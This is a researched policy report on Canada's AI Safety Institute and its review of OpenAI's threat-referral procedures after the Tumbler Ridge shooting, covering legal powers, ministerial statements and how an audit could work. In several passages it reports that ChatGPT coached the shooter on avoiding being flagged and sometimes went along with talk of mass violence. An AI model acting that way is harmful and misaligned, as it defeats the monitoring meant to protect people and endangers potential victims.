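On the call, Solomon also backed a request by David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, for an apology to Tumbler Ridge. Eby was due to speak to Altman the next day, according to paNOW's *OpenAI agrees to strengthen safeguards following B.C. mass shooting* (2026). Altman apologised seven weeks later in a letter to the community dated 23 April, which Tumbler RidgeLines published. He wrote that he had agreed with Eby and the town's mayor, Darryl Krakowka, that a public apology was necessary, but that people needed time to grieve first.

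*OpenAI's Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian community* (Newton) quotes the central sentence of the letter, in which Altman said he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" to the account banned in June. Altman expressed regret for the decision not to call the police, but he did not say in that sentence that anyone had broken the company's rules. OpenAI's position has been that the case fell short of its threshold at the time. The American Bazaar therefore goes too far in taking the sentence as an admission of a lapse in protocol. A spokesperson confirmed to Fortune (2026) that the letter was genuine but would not add to it.

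When British Columbia sued OpenAI in September, the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the company had taken no meaningful steps since the apology to address the concerns of survivors, families and the town, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). Sharma was speaking for a plaintiff, and OpenAI had by then published a description of its referral process and introduced its alerts for parents. OpenAI's representative told reporters that the company "remains committed to working collaboratively with government and law enforcement officials", but did not point to a police contact in operation or a number of old cases reviewed.

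## What is the Canadian AI Safety Institute, and what can it demand from a company?

The Canadian AI Safety Institute, which Solomon asked in March for advice on OpenAI, is a research office inside a federal department. It can test AI models, pay academics to study their risks and ask companies for documents, but it has no known legal power to make a company cooperate.

### Origins

François-Philippe Champagne, then the innovation minister, launched the Institute in Montreal on 12 November 2024. Hemmadi reported in *Canada just launched its own AI safety institute* (2024) that Champagne had shown interest in the idea a year earlier at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, where Britain and the United States announced their own institutes.

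According to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), the government created the institute because experts had warned that people could misuse AI for disinformation, cyberattacks and election interference, and because ministers wanted a body that understood the most advanced systems. Champagne also had an economic motive. He told Hemmadi's publication, The Logic, that people need to feel AI is safe before they will use it, and that wider use would raise productivity. The announcement did not cover what a company should do about a user who might hurt someone.

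### Structure, money and staff

The Institute is part of Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal industry department. A dedicated office there oversees the research agenda and deals with foreign counterparts. Most of the research happens elsewhere, in two streams.

CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that also runs much of the national AI research strategy, manages the first stream. It funds academics to study questions they largely propose themselves. According to CIFAR (2024), a council guides the programme, with experts from CIFAR, the National Research Council (the government's research agency) and Canada's three national AI institutes. The National Research Council carries out the second stream, which consists of projects the government chooses.

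The institute's founding budget was $50 million over five years. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports that CIFAR received $27 million and, in 2025, awarded $2.4 million to 12 projects, on subjects including coordinated disinformation and AI-generated evidence in court. The work most relevant to the Tumbler Ridge shooting is at Mila, the AI institute in Montreal, where researchers are studying the risks of companion chatbots and building safeguards for vulnerable users.

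If CIFAR's money comes out of the $50 million, as the announcements suggest, that leaves $23 million, or about $4.6 million a year, for the office, the government projects and international work. By late 2025 the Institute had started 13 government projects, on subjects such as deepfake detection and the risks of autonomous AI agents. The count comes from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing to help Solomon answer questions in parliament.

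Neither that briefing nor the website of the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute gives a staff number, but the budget allows a rough guess. At $150,000 a person, including benefits, $4.6 million would pay for about 30 people if the Institute spent it on nothing else. The original budget therefore probably supported a smaller team, unless the department lent the Institute staff.

The Institute's executive director, Alexandra Dostal, is also ISED's senior assistant deputy minister for strategic policy, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026). ISED was the Canadian party to the memorandum, and a director-general signed it on Dostal's behalf.

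The Institute's staff are public servants in a department that works for Solomon, so their review of OpenAI is advice to the minister who negotiated with the company. They may write a frank report, but they don't have the independence of a privacy commissioner. The Institute does get some outside advice on research priorities from the Government of Canada's *Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

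### Legal powers

No statute appears to give the Institute power to compel documents, enter a company's offices or impose a penalty. Research Money, a Canadian publication on research policy, reported in February 2025 that the Institute would have no regulatory authority because its role was to fund research and inform policy. The Institute's website describes research, joint testing and guidance, and mentions no enforcement powers. That omission is weak evidence by itself, but a federal office would need legal authority to compel a private company to hand over its records, and nobody in government has pointed to any.

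Mark Schaan, a senior ISED official, told senators on 25 February 2026, the day after the ministers met OpenAI, that Canada did not "yet have an AI-specific general application statute" (Senate of Canada, *Evidence*, 2026). He objected to the idea that AI was therefore unregulated, citing the Criminal Code, the private-sector privacy law and rules for particular industries such as finance. Those laws do bind AI companies, but police, courts and other regulators enforce them, not the Institute. British Columbia's privacy commissioner, for example, could order OpenAI to produce documents, while the Institute could only ask for them.

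Ottawa presented the Institute in 2024 alongside the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which would have created binding rules and a commissioner to help enforce them. The bill was stalled in committee when Champagne launched the Institute. It died in 2025 when the parliamentary session ended, and the government has since said it will not bring back the same bill, as the law professor Ignacio Cofone wrote in Policy Options (2026). For now, Canada has the Institute, which is a research body, but not the enforcement that was planned with it. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a think tank, has urged Ottawa to consider investigation and enforcement mechanisms such as the commissioner proposed in the bill.

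The Institute can publish its own research, including tests of a product that anyone can buy. It has no evident right to publish a company's confidential documents over the company's objection, so what it can disclose depends largely on what it promised in order to see them. The Australian memorandum gives some idea of the terms ISED accepts from a friendly government. Each side is expected to keep the other's information confidential and to coordinate public statements in advance, and the two do not intend to share information about identifiable people. On similar terms with OpenAI, the Institute could study written procedures but would struggle to examine, let alone describe, how the company handled a particular user.

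A company that refused to cooperate with the Institute would still face political pressure. Ministers had already threatened legislation, and a refusal a few weeks after eight deaths would have strengthened the case for it. This pressure can get a company to hand over documents. It is less effective at getting answers to awkward follow-up questions, because the company can cooperate just enough to avoid a public dispute. The pressure also weakens as public attention moves elsewhere.

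### Is there an agreement with OpenAI?

Neither Ottawa nor OpenAI appears to have published an agreement on the Institute's access. OpenAI must have consented in some form, since Solomon said in April that the Institute had gained access to all of the company's "protocols", according to Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols*. But a company can give access in many ways, from signing a contract to emailing a folder.

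The closest thing to public terms is a commitment from March. According to The Tyee (2026), Altman offered Canadian experts access to OpenAI's safety office, which goes further than Solomon's written statement. Neither account identifies the Institute as the body that would get access, or specifies which records it could see and what it could publish.

In August 2025 Ottawa announced that it had signed a memorandum of understanding with Cohere, a Toronto AI developer, to promote Canadian AI and explore its use in government, according to CP24's *Ottawa signs agreement with Canadian AI startup* (2025). ISED's briefing for Solomon presents the memorandum as one of the Institute's partnerships on safety research and testing. The briefing predates the shooting, so it doesn't show whether a similar arrangement with OpenAI followed. If one did, publishing even a summary of it would let outsiders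 judge how much the Institute could find out.

### The British and American institutes

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also rely largely on developers' consent. Hemmadi reported that their governments set them up partly to test models that developers submitted voluntarily. At Bletchley in 2023, eight major developers agreed to let the British institute check their products before launch, but it then had trouble getting access to them. This is a reason for caution about Altman's promises to Solomon, because the eight companies had also made their promises in public, to a government with a well-prepared testing body.

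In August 2024, three months before Canada's Institute existed, the US AI Safety Institute signed memorandums with OpenAI and Anthropic. These set up a framework for access to major new models before and after their release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The agreement with OpenAI was about models, and nothing in NIST's description suggests that American officials could use it to read the company's criteria for calling the police or to look at the accounts it had banned.

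The U.S. government also has more influence over OpenAI than Canada's does. In June 2026, OpenAI restricted the release of a new model at President Donald Trump's request, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). The restriction is better evidence of a president's influence over a company based in his country than of the Center's own power. Canada has to rely mainly on the prospect of regulating OpenAI's Canadian business.

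A small institute can make up for some of this by using its partners' results. Leading AI companies have pushed for the national institutes to work together so that their models do not have to be tested by each one. Sharing results makes sense for model tests, because a model that helps with a cyberattack in London will probably do so in Toronto. It would be less useful for a review of referrals, where much depends on Canadian privacy law and on whether OpenAI knows whom to call at the RCMP.

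### Does testing models prepare the Institute for this review?

In a typical evaluation, researchers give a model a large set of prompts, score the answers against a standard and repeat the test to see whether the results hold. The Institute has taken part in such tests with other national institutes, contributing Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. Schaan told senators that its work covers deepfakes, cyber capabilities, malicious uses and AI alignment (whether systems do what their makers intend).

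Some of that skill carries over, because OpenAI's process starts with software that scans conversations, and evaluators know how to measure what such software misses. They could write several hundred conversations, some in the voice of novelists and some in the voice of attackers, and count how many of each the system flagged. They could also check whether ChatGPT still coaches people on how to avoid being flagged, as Mother Jones found it had done for Van Rootselaar. They could run this second test without special access, but they would need OpenAI's help to test the flagging system.

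In June 2025 the software flagged the account, and people later decided not to call the police. To judge that decision, a reviewer has to know how threat assessors distinguish violent talk from preparation for violence, and what privacy law allows. The reviewer also has to pull a sample of old cases, interview the staff who handled them, and find out who could overrule whom, which is closer to an audit than to an experiment. The Institute's published priorities for 2025–26 were assessing AI systems, studying how they behave in the real world, and developing techniques to make them safer, none of which trains it to audit a company's staff.

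The Institute could bring in people who have that training. The RCMP employs investigators, and CIFAR's programme involves more than 55 experts from several disciplines. But academics on independent grants are not obliged to work for a minister on request, and OpenAI might object to showing them its files. Without such help, the Institute was a sensible choice to examine OpenAI's "model", as Solomon put it in his March statement, but a much less obvious choice to assess the "protocols" he spoke of in April.

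### Changes in 2026

Since the shooting, the Institute has gained money and foreign partners, but no announced legal powers. In *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (June 2026), the federal government promised the Institute $50 million to track emerging risks, advance technical research and "conduct transparent evaluations of AI models". The amount matches the founding budget, but the money is probably new, because the strategy describes it as an investment to "expand" the Institute. If so, it would bring the total announced since 2024 to $100 million. The commitment gives no period for spending the money.

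The word "transparent" could prove important. The Institute's first blog post, published on 8 July, covers what information evaluators should share so that people can understand and trust their results. That advice concerns tests of AI systems, but it would be odd for the Institute to hold its own work on OpenAI to a lower standard.

Cofone objects that the strategy gives the Institute no authority to stop a company from deploying a system. He argues that Canada is therefore relying on the Institute and a voluntary certificate for trustworthy AI products, neither of which binds anyone. His general point is sound, but a power to block products would have done little in the Tumbler Ridge case. A power to demand records would have been more useful, and the strategy's commitment to the Institute does not include that either. The regulator proposed in Bill C-34, the online safety bill tabled the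 same month, would be separate from the Institute.

The government has also put money into safety research outside the Institute. In September, Solomon announced up to $300 million from Canada and Germany for LawZero, Bengio's non-profit, which is trying to build a safer kind of AI, according to paNOW's *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026). That is up to six times what the strategy promised the Institute, though Germany is paying part of it.

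Most of the Institute's other gains are international. In July, it signed a memorandum with its South Korean counterpart to exchange information on AI risks and evaluations, according to Canada NewsWire's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026). In October, Britain and Canada renewed a partnership between their institutes. The two governments plan regular exchanges on evaluation methods and will explore coordinating tests and swapping staff, which could be particularly valuable to a small team, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). In November, Canada signed an international declaration on AI safety and security alongside other countries and developers including OpenAI, according to Nichols's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The declaration does not give the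 Institute any powers under Canadian law.

BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026) reported on 22 September that Solomon has discussed a more ambitious idea with his G7 counterparts, an international "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before companies release them. Such a board might catch a model that gives dangerous advice, but it would test models before release, and OpenAI's decision about Van Rootselaar concerned a customer who was already using the product.

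## Did the Institute get OpenAI's protocols, and what has it reported?

Solomon said on 10 April 2026 that the Institute had access to all of OpenAI's "protocols", meaning its safety procedures. But on 30 April he said the Institute was still working out what it would get. On 15 June he told a parliamentary committee that its assessment was still under way. A search on 6 December 2026 found no later update, and no evidence that the Institute had finished a report, given one to the minister or published one.

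### The two statements in April

Solomon made the first statement on a panel at the Liberal Party's convention in Montreal, while discussing the government's planned online harms bill. *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (Karadeglija, 2026) reported him saying that the Institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was working on a report, and promising that "we will get accountability."

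Karadeglija's article quotes the word "protocols" directly, but "all" is her paraphrase. Solomon may have said that the Institute had all of OpenAI's protocols, or only all those the Institute had asked for.

Solomon made the second statement to reporters 20 days later, after an event in Ottawa on young people's views of AI. *Ottawa will wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge before regulating* (Lethbridge News Now, 2026) reports that he said the Institute was working on "the parameters of exactly what they're going to get". He indicated that the two sides were negotiating over sensitive information about algorithms. Asked how far the Institute had got, he said it was "probably a little beyond negotiating the info" and that the engagement was well underway. The article noted the contrast with the 10 April statement but gave no explanation from Solomon.

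Both accounts come from Solomon alone. Neither article quotes the Institute or OpenAI on what changed hands.

### Which statement was right?

Solomon may have overstated the Institute's progress at the convention. On 30 April he talked about documents the Institute was "going to get", and said of OpenAI, "we don't understand what's in the black box of their enforcement threshold". The threshold for calling the police was the part of the protocols that mattered most in the Tumbler Ridge case. If the Institute had held every protocol for three weeks, the minister it was advising should have had some idea of the threshold, unless its staff had not yet briefed him.

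He may also have been describing an agreement in principle and simplifying it for a party audience. OpenAI could have promised access before the two sides settled which files the Institute would see, who could read them and what those readers could write down afterwards. This would fit his later comment that the two sides were "coming to terms with the scale and scope of it". It fits less well with his claim that the Institute was already working on a report, since without documents its staff would have had little to write about beyond what OpenAI had already made public.

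A third possibility is that the Institute had only some of the documents. OpenAI could have sent its written instructions for reviewers fairly quickly. Details of the software that scans conversations are more sensitive, because competitors could copy them and users could exploit them to avoid detection. Partial access would explain both the early start on a report and the later talks about algorithms. The main difficulty with this explanation is Solomon's "black box" remark, because the written instructions should have explained how reviewers decide on a referral. He could have meant the threshold at which the software flags a conversation, or OpenAI may have withheld the referral criteria as well.

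The most likely explanation is that OpenAI had agreed to open its procedures and may have sent some of them, and Solomon described this as access to everything. His second statement deserves more weight than the first because it is more detailed, he gave it in answer to reporters' questions, and it made his own review look less advanced, which a minister has little reason to do unless it is true. Whichever reading is correct, the Institute did not yet have everything it wanted at the end of April.

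The government could show whether the Institute received OpenAI's protocols by publishing a list of the documents the company supplied, with the dates. It could do this without revealing what the documents contain.

### A changing assignment

Solomon has described the Institute's task in several ways, which also makes it hard to tell how far the review has got. paNOW reported that his 4 March statement mentioned OpenAI's "model". BetaKit, covering the same statement, wrote that he would ask the Institute to examine the company's promised report on repeat violators. In April he spoke of protocols.

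By June the Institute's task seemed to have grown again. Solomon told the House of Commons industry committee that he had demanded that OpenAI work with the Institute to "review all other past incidents" and make sure the company had reported them to the police, according to the committee's transcript.

| Date | What the Institute was to examine, according to Solomon | How far it had got |
|---|---|---|
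| 4 March | OpenAI's "model", and its promised report on detection systems | Solomon was about to ask it |
| 10 April | OpenAI's "protocols" | It had access and was working on a report |
| 30 April | The protocols, apparently with information about algorithms | It was still settling what it would receive |
| 15 June | Past incidents that OpenAI might have needed to report | It was "still working very closely on assessing" |

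These tasks require very different kinds of access. The Institute could test ChatGPT with little more than an ordinary account. It could study OpenAI's report on repeat violators only after the company wrote one, and there is no public sign that OpenAI has done so. To check past incidents, the Institute would need to read what particular users wrote, or at least OpenAI's notes on them, which would raise privacy problems that reviewing written procedures does not.

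If Solomon meant his June description literally, it would be the most important change. Under his March statement, OpenAI was to recheck its old cases without the Institute. But in June he was answering a broad question aloud, and he also mentioned police contacts and mental health experts in the same sentence. He may have merged separate items from his March list, so the remark is weak evidence that anyone at the Institute has looked at an actual case.

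None of these statements set a deadline. Without a deadline or a fixed task, the public cannot tell when to expect a result or whether the Institute is late.

### The review from May to December

When Solomon appeared before the committee on 15 June, Parm Bains, a Liberal member from British Columbia, raised Tumbler Ridge and asked what accountability measures were in place. Solomon said the Institute had not finished its assessment, then discussed the online safety bill that the government had tabled five days earlier. He did not say whether the Institute now had the information it had been negotiating for.

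Nobody asked Solomon whether the Institute had seen the criteria for calling the police, though his answer could have cleared up much of the confusion from April. Bains gave the rest of his time to a colleague, who asked about jobs. Opposition members asked Solomon about cybersecurity, copyright, data centres and his national AI strategy, but not about OpenAI.

Solomon said the government was doubling the Institute's budget and added that "it has to be more robust to make these kinds of assessments". He seemed to be acknowledging that the Institute was stretched by the job he had given it. At the same meeting, he said the government would also consult the Institute when choosing an AI tool to offer every post-secondary student.

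His answer also shows that the bill was before parliament while the Institute was still reviewing the protocols. Six weeks earlier, on 30 April, Solomon had said the government must "first see what's in there before we can regulate". The Institute's staff may have given ministers interim advice, but Solomon did not mention any to the committee.

In July, the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's website listed no work on OpenAI. This is weak evidence that the Institute had done none, because it had only just begun to publish blog posts. The page also predates anything the Institute did in the autumn.

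On 10 November, nine months after the attack, Solomon held a press conference in Vancouver, where a reporter for the British Columbia news site Sitka Media asked him whether Canada had enough safeguards. He mentioned the Institute's extra funding and its work on "model testing, model evaluations, model release, and incident reporting", according to *Minister shares concerns about ‘frontier of AI’* (Jäger, 2026). The article doesn't report him mentioning the OpenAI review. The question was about advanced AI in general, so he had no obligation to bring it up, but a completed review would have been an obvious example to use when defending his safety record in the province where the shooting took place.

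### Is there a report?

The 6 December search did not fully cover written answers to parliamentary questions or committee transcripts from the autumn, so it could have missed a short update in either. It is less likely to have missed a published report on OpenAI, because newspapers had followed the case closely all year.

A private report is more plausible. In March, Solomon asked for expert advice to his office, which the Institute could give in a private memo or briefing. In April he promised accountability, but neither article from that month reports a promise to publish the findings. He could have had a good reason to keep them private, because police were still investigating and OpenAI may have supplied documents in confidence. Even then, he could say that he had received a report and when.

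The review may also still be under way, or it may have tapered off once the government had a bill to defend. The Institute cannot force a company to hand over records, so OpenAI could delay the work by responding slowly to requests, though there is no public evidence that it did. Solomon may equally be silent because a small staff is still working through a large number of documents.

OpenAI has been more open about its arrangements with other outside organisations. On 16 November, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four that would independently assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The company also set out protocols covering how the parties agree on the scope of the work and resolve disputes, where assessors see sensitive material, how they can talk to employees, and when they may publish.

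Those assessments concern AI models, and the announcement does not present them as a check on decisions to call the police. However, OpenAI evidently believes it can publish the terms on which outsiders see confidential material without revealing the material itself, which weakens one possible excuse for secrecy. If the Canadian government agreed, OpenAI could also publish the terms of the Institute's access. That would show what the Institute was entitled to see and answer part of the question Solomon left open on 30 April.

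Rijo found that OpenAI's October figure on referrals lacked a baseline. An official body with access to the company's records could also have supplied one by comparing the numbers before and after OpenAI loosened its criteria.

### What September revealed

On 24 September, Mother Jones published Mark Follman's investigation, which, according to Vennavally-Rao, was the first public report of what the shooter's two ChatGPT accounts contained. In the chats, she discussed mass violence at length, and ChatGPT sometimes refused to take part and sometimes went along.

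Solomon's office said the next day that he had not previously known of the specific conversations, and that the magazine's findings raised serious questions about how OpenAI had responded to warning signs (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister not aware of specifics of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT interactions*). Karadeglija also reports that he was unaware of the "extent" of the interactions. A minister could know that the shooter had written about violence for months without having seen the messages, but if Solomon did not know the extent either, he had little idea how serious the case was.

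The chats also show that ministers' explanation of the failure was incomplete, because it left out what ChatGPT wrote back to the shooter. At the April event Miller, the culture minister, said the failure was "fundamentally a human error", though he added that he did not want to diminish OpenAI's responsibility. Solomon made a similar point to the committee in June, saying that the AI itself had brought up the shooter's behaviour and that nobody had escalated it. The ministers were right about the ban in June 2025, but Solomon had not seen ChatGPT's replies when he spoke to the committee.

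### What Solomon's answer implies about the Institute

The September statement leaves open whether the Institute got access to OpenAI's protocols. The protocols are general instructions, separate from the records of Van Rootselaar's chats, so the Institute could have received all of them without reading any of those chats.

It also does not prove that nobody at the Institute had seen the chats. OpenAI might have shown them to a few officials on condition that they not share the contents, even with the minister, but this seems unlikely. The Institute was supposed to be advising Solomon's office, so it would have been odd for its staff to read the most important evidence in the case and leave him to learn about it from a magazine.

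Whatever advice Solomon had received, the statement shows that nobody had told him what the specific conversations were, more than seven months after the shooting and almost seven months after he asked for the Institute's help. He therefore had no independent way to judge O'Leary's assurance that OpenAI would now refer the first account to the police. He also helped present a bill covering chatbots without knowing what ChatGPT had written to the shooter.

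There were legitimate reasons for him not to know. Ministers generally try to stay out of police investigations, and the chats were potential evidence, so a minister who demanded to read them could have been accused of interfering. In February, reporters asked Justice Minister Fraser how the government could tell whether anything needed to change if it didn't have the details of the case. He replied that law enforcement was gathering that information and that "there may be an opportunity to review what specifically took place", CFJC Today reported.

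But Fraser also said that the government needed to understand which conversations police were "currently blind to", because this could help prevent other tragedies. Someone at the Institute, with permission from the police and OpenAI, could have read the file for Solomon and told him in general terms whether the chatbot had behaved as the company said it should. Follman had read large parts of the record by late September, when the minister in charge of the federal response still did not know what it contained.

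### The second account

OpenAI has not said whether its systems flagged the account Van Rootselaar used after her ban. Follman told CTV News that he had sent the company several rounds of detailed questions and asked for interviews, but had received no answer about this or anything else in his reporting.

The gap goes back to February, when O'Leary wrote only that OpenAI had discovered the account after the shooter's name became public. "Discovered" most naturally means that the company had not connected the account to the banned user, but software could still have flagged the conversations as violent without recognising who was writing them.

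The answer would change what OpenAI needs to fix. If its software flagged nothing, the weakness was in detection, and a looser threshold for calling the police would not have helped. If a reviewer dismissed a flag, OpenAI's staff missed a second chance to stop her. Depending on when she wrote the messages, this might have happened after the company adopted its more flexible criteria. If a flag sat unreviewed in a queue, the company may have needed more reviewers.

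This is a simple factual question, and OpenAI could answer it without quoting any messages. The lawsuits are probably one reason it has stayed silent, since admitting that it flagged the account would help the plaintiffs. That reason applies less to a confidential answer to the Institute. Neither Solomon nor the Institute appears to have said publicly whether the Institute asked.

The California order to release the shooter's chats with ChatGPT would let the Institute read them without OpenAI's permission, but the transcripts would not necessarily show whether software flagged a message or a reviewer opened it. OpenAI keeps those records separately, if it has them at all, and the Institute would still have to ask for them.

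## What would a review have to examine?

A review of OpenAI could mean testing how ChatGPT answers, reading the company's written procedures, or auditing decisions its staff have already made. Solomon has described the Institute's task in ways that fit each of these at different times. Only an audit could establish why OpenAI did not call the police in June 2025, but it would need the records that are hardest to get.

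### Testing how ChatGPT answers

To test the model, researchers would pose as a user who talks about violence and record whether ChatGPT refuses, tries to calm the user down or helps.

Test results would describe ChatGPT as it is now. The Institute would learn more about how ChatGPT answered Van Rootselaar by reading the transcripts that a California judge has ordered released. Tests could then show whether other users would get similar replies today.

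Testers would have to script conversations that last for days and gradually become more worrying. Van Rootselaar wrote about gun violence over several days, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken during long exchanges, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse*. Testers who asked only single questions would miss this problem.

Outsiders can also test some of what OpenAI does after a worrying conversation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) describes a nonprofit's tests with simulated child users. The group judged 41% of ChatGPT's replies harmful, and said the alerts that OpenAI had promised to send parents of children in crisis almost never came. The article relies on the group's own account and doesn't say how many tests it ran, so the percentage may be unreliable.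 Such tests are still useful because they can reveal missing alerts, which reading OpenAI's procedures could not. Researchers could not safely test police referrals this way unless OpenAI agreed to stop the fake cases before they reached an officer.

However good the tests were, they would not explain the decision of June 2025, because ChatGPT did not make it.

### Reading the procedures

For the second kind of review, the Institute would need the referral criteria that applied in June 2025, the instructions and training material for reviewers, the form they used to rate risk, and a list of who could approve or block a referral. It would also need the automated system's settings and a log of changes to them. Current versions would not be enough, since OpenAI has rewritten its criteria.

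These documents could show whether reviewers were looking for a plan or for a more general risk. They could also show whether the rules gave OpenAI's global affairs team, which allegedly overruled the company's investigators, a role in referrals. If the allegation is true, OpenAI broke its own procedure if the team had no such role, and the procedure was badly designed if it did.

The Institute should also check how much of a user's history reviewers could open. OpenAI wrote in its April description of the process that reviewers have only limited access to user information. O'Leary defended the 2025 decision as based on "what we could see at that time". A reviewer who saw only a few flagged messages would have had much less evidence than one who read several days of messages.

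Written procedures show what staff were supposed to do. They do not show whether anyone had time to do it.

### Auditing past decisions

An audit would start with the case file: the flagged messages, the reviewers' notes, any risk rating, the internal discussion about calling the police, and the name and role of whoever made the decision. If Van Rootselaar appealed her ban, the file should also include the appeal. Law360 Canada's *OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge tragedy* calls for regular independent audits and clear records of how companies reach such decisions. An audit would depend on those records, and OpenAI has not said what its staff wrote down at the time.

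To tell whether the decision was unusual, auditors would need to see other accounts that OpenAI banned for violence around the same time, including any it referred to the police, as well as the complete file. If Van Rootselaar's chats looked much like hundreds of others that OpenAI did not refer, its reviewers were probably consistent, and OpenAI would need to justify the threshold itself. If her chats looked worse than those in cases OpenAI did refer, someone probably misapplied the threshold.

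Auditors could reduce hindsight bias by removing the names and giving the whole batch to assessors who don't know which user later killed people. This would have been easier before September, when Mother Jones made parts of that user's chats public.

A review would have the most difficulty learning what happened to the users whom OpenAI did not refer to police. The company sees what people type but usually can't know what they do afterwards. Matching every banned user against police records would show this, but it would also give police the names of many harmless people. Reviewers could instead do a narrower check of whether OpenAI had ever flagged people charged with serious violence. This would find attackers the company had missed, but not how many harmless users it had reported.

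### An invented example

Auditors need both numbers, because reducing one kind of error usually means making more of the other. The figures in the following example are fictional.

Suppose that 10 million people use a chatbot and 10 of them are planning an attack. Software screens every conversation and flags 9 of the 10 planners, but it also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, or about 10,000 people. Human reviewers read the flagged cases and refer 90% of the flagged planners and 1% of the others to the police. The police receive about 108 names, of which about 8 are planners.

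Now suppose that the company loosens its criteria, so that reviewers refer 95% of the flagged planners and 5% of the others.

| | Strict review | Looser review |
|---|---|---|
| Planners referred, out of 10 | about 8.1 | about 8.6 |
| Other people referred | about 100 | about 500 |
| Share of referrals that are right | 7.5% | 1.7% |

The looser criteria add about 400 wrong referrals and find, on average, less than half of one additional planner, which is nearly 900 wrong referrals for each additional planner found. They would still miss the tenth planner, whom the software never flagged. Finding that person would require the company to change the screening, which would probably send reviewers many more harmless cases.

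Most referrals in this example are wrong mainly because planners are rare. With 100 planners instead of 10, 45% of the strict review's referrals would be correct, even though the software and the reviewers were no more accurate.

OpenAI has not published the figures needed to replace these invented ones. Rijo noted that the company did not say how many users or conversations its "over 200" referrals came from. Even with that number, auditors would need the police to tell them how the referrals turned out.

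### What the errors cost

When a company misses a real attacker, people may die. A wrong referral is less serious, but it affects someone who has done nothing. Police may read conversations that the person thought were private, then come to their door. *BTAM* (Daviess, 2026), a review of research on threat assessment in American schools, mentions a 10-year-old whom police arrested over joking comments that others had mistaken for serious threats. People who hear such stories may also stop telling chatbots about violent thoughts, in which case the chatbots can't direct them to help.

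Wrong referrals take up police time. In the example, about one referral in 13 would lead officers to a real planner under the strict review, compared with about one in 60 under the looser one. Officers who had found nothing dozens of times might take the next referral less seriously.

Reviewers may still prefer to over-report, since a missed attacker can end up in the news and an unnecessary police visit usually doesn't. *Ethicality forms a challenge in the implementation of structured violence risk screening*, a study of two Swedish emergency psychiatric units, quotes a staff member who said they might rate an unfamiliar patient as high-risk "just to be safe". A colleague saw little harm in this, because the patient "will not be mistreated in any way". That may be true on a ward, where a high rating mostly makes staff more careful, but the argument is weaker when the next step is a call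 to the police.

Schools can often respond without the police. Daviess cites two large studies in which law enforcement took action after only 1% and 1.8% of threat assessments. Schools that use threat assessment teams are also more likely to offer counselling and meet with parents. OpenAI has fewer choices. It can ban users and alert some parents, and in April it said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact it could notify if the user might need support. More options like this would let OpenAI act on doubtful cases with less harm if it is wrong, though a parent or trusted contact is no substitute for the police when someone is about to attack.

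### What violent talk predicts

In *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings*, Peterson, Erickson and colleagues (2021) studied 170 people who carried out mass shootings in the United States between 1966 and 2019. Of these, 79 (46%) had told someone beforehand that they intended harm, including 12 of the 13 who attacked primary or secondary schools.

The warnings were often vague. Only 35 of the 79 had threatened a shooting, while the other 44 had talked about violence more generally. Peterson and colleagues concluded that assessors who concentrate on specific threats may miss chances to intervene. This supports OpenAI's decision to stop expecting users to spell out a target, means and timing. But the data predate ChatGPT, and only 10 of the 79 had revealed their intentions online. People may tell a chatbot things they would not tell a classmate, and may do so for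 different reasons.

A study of attackers also cannot show how many people talk about violence and never attack anyone. Research on school threats comes closer. *Student attacks following a school threat assessment* (Kerere, Cornell and colleagues, 2025) examined 14,126 cases from Florida schools, all involving threats that somebody had found worrying enough to assess. An attack followed in 1,533 of them, about 11%, but only 38, or roughly one case in 370, involved a serious injury.

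The school teams were fairly good at judging which threats were serious. About a third of the threats they judged serious led to an attack, compared with less than a tenth of those they considered passing remarks. Most of the threats they judged serious still did not lead to an attack, perhaps partly because the schools intervened. The teams could talk to the student, parents and teachers. OpenAI's reviewers work mainly from what a user has typed, so they will probably be worse at judging threats.

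A low rating can also go out of date. Daviess describes a student in Colorado whose school assessed him as a "low-level risk" before he killed another student and himself in 2013. The assessors had not considered all the available information, and the school did not follow up enough. Daviess recommends reassessing even minor threats when new information appears. A ban makes that difficult for OpenAI because the company can no longer observe the user.

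### How well can software and people detect the risk?

There is little direct evidence on how well AI systems or company reviewers identify future attackers from their chats. Suicide prevention offers a rough comparison, since it also involves predicting a rare act from what people say and do. *Suicide risk assessment* (Teismann, Janssen and Heering, 2026) reviewed the research and concluded that neither clinicians nor AI could predict suicidal behaviour well enough to guide decisions about individual patients. Early results with AI had looked promising, but later work lowered expectations, especially about predicting when someone would act.

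Even clinicians who had met their patients made both kinds of error. In one analysis that Teismann and colleagues cite, about 80% of the patients clinicians had rated high-risk did not go on to harm themselves. Of the patients who did harm themselves, clinicians had rated 70% as not at risk.

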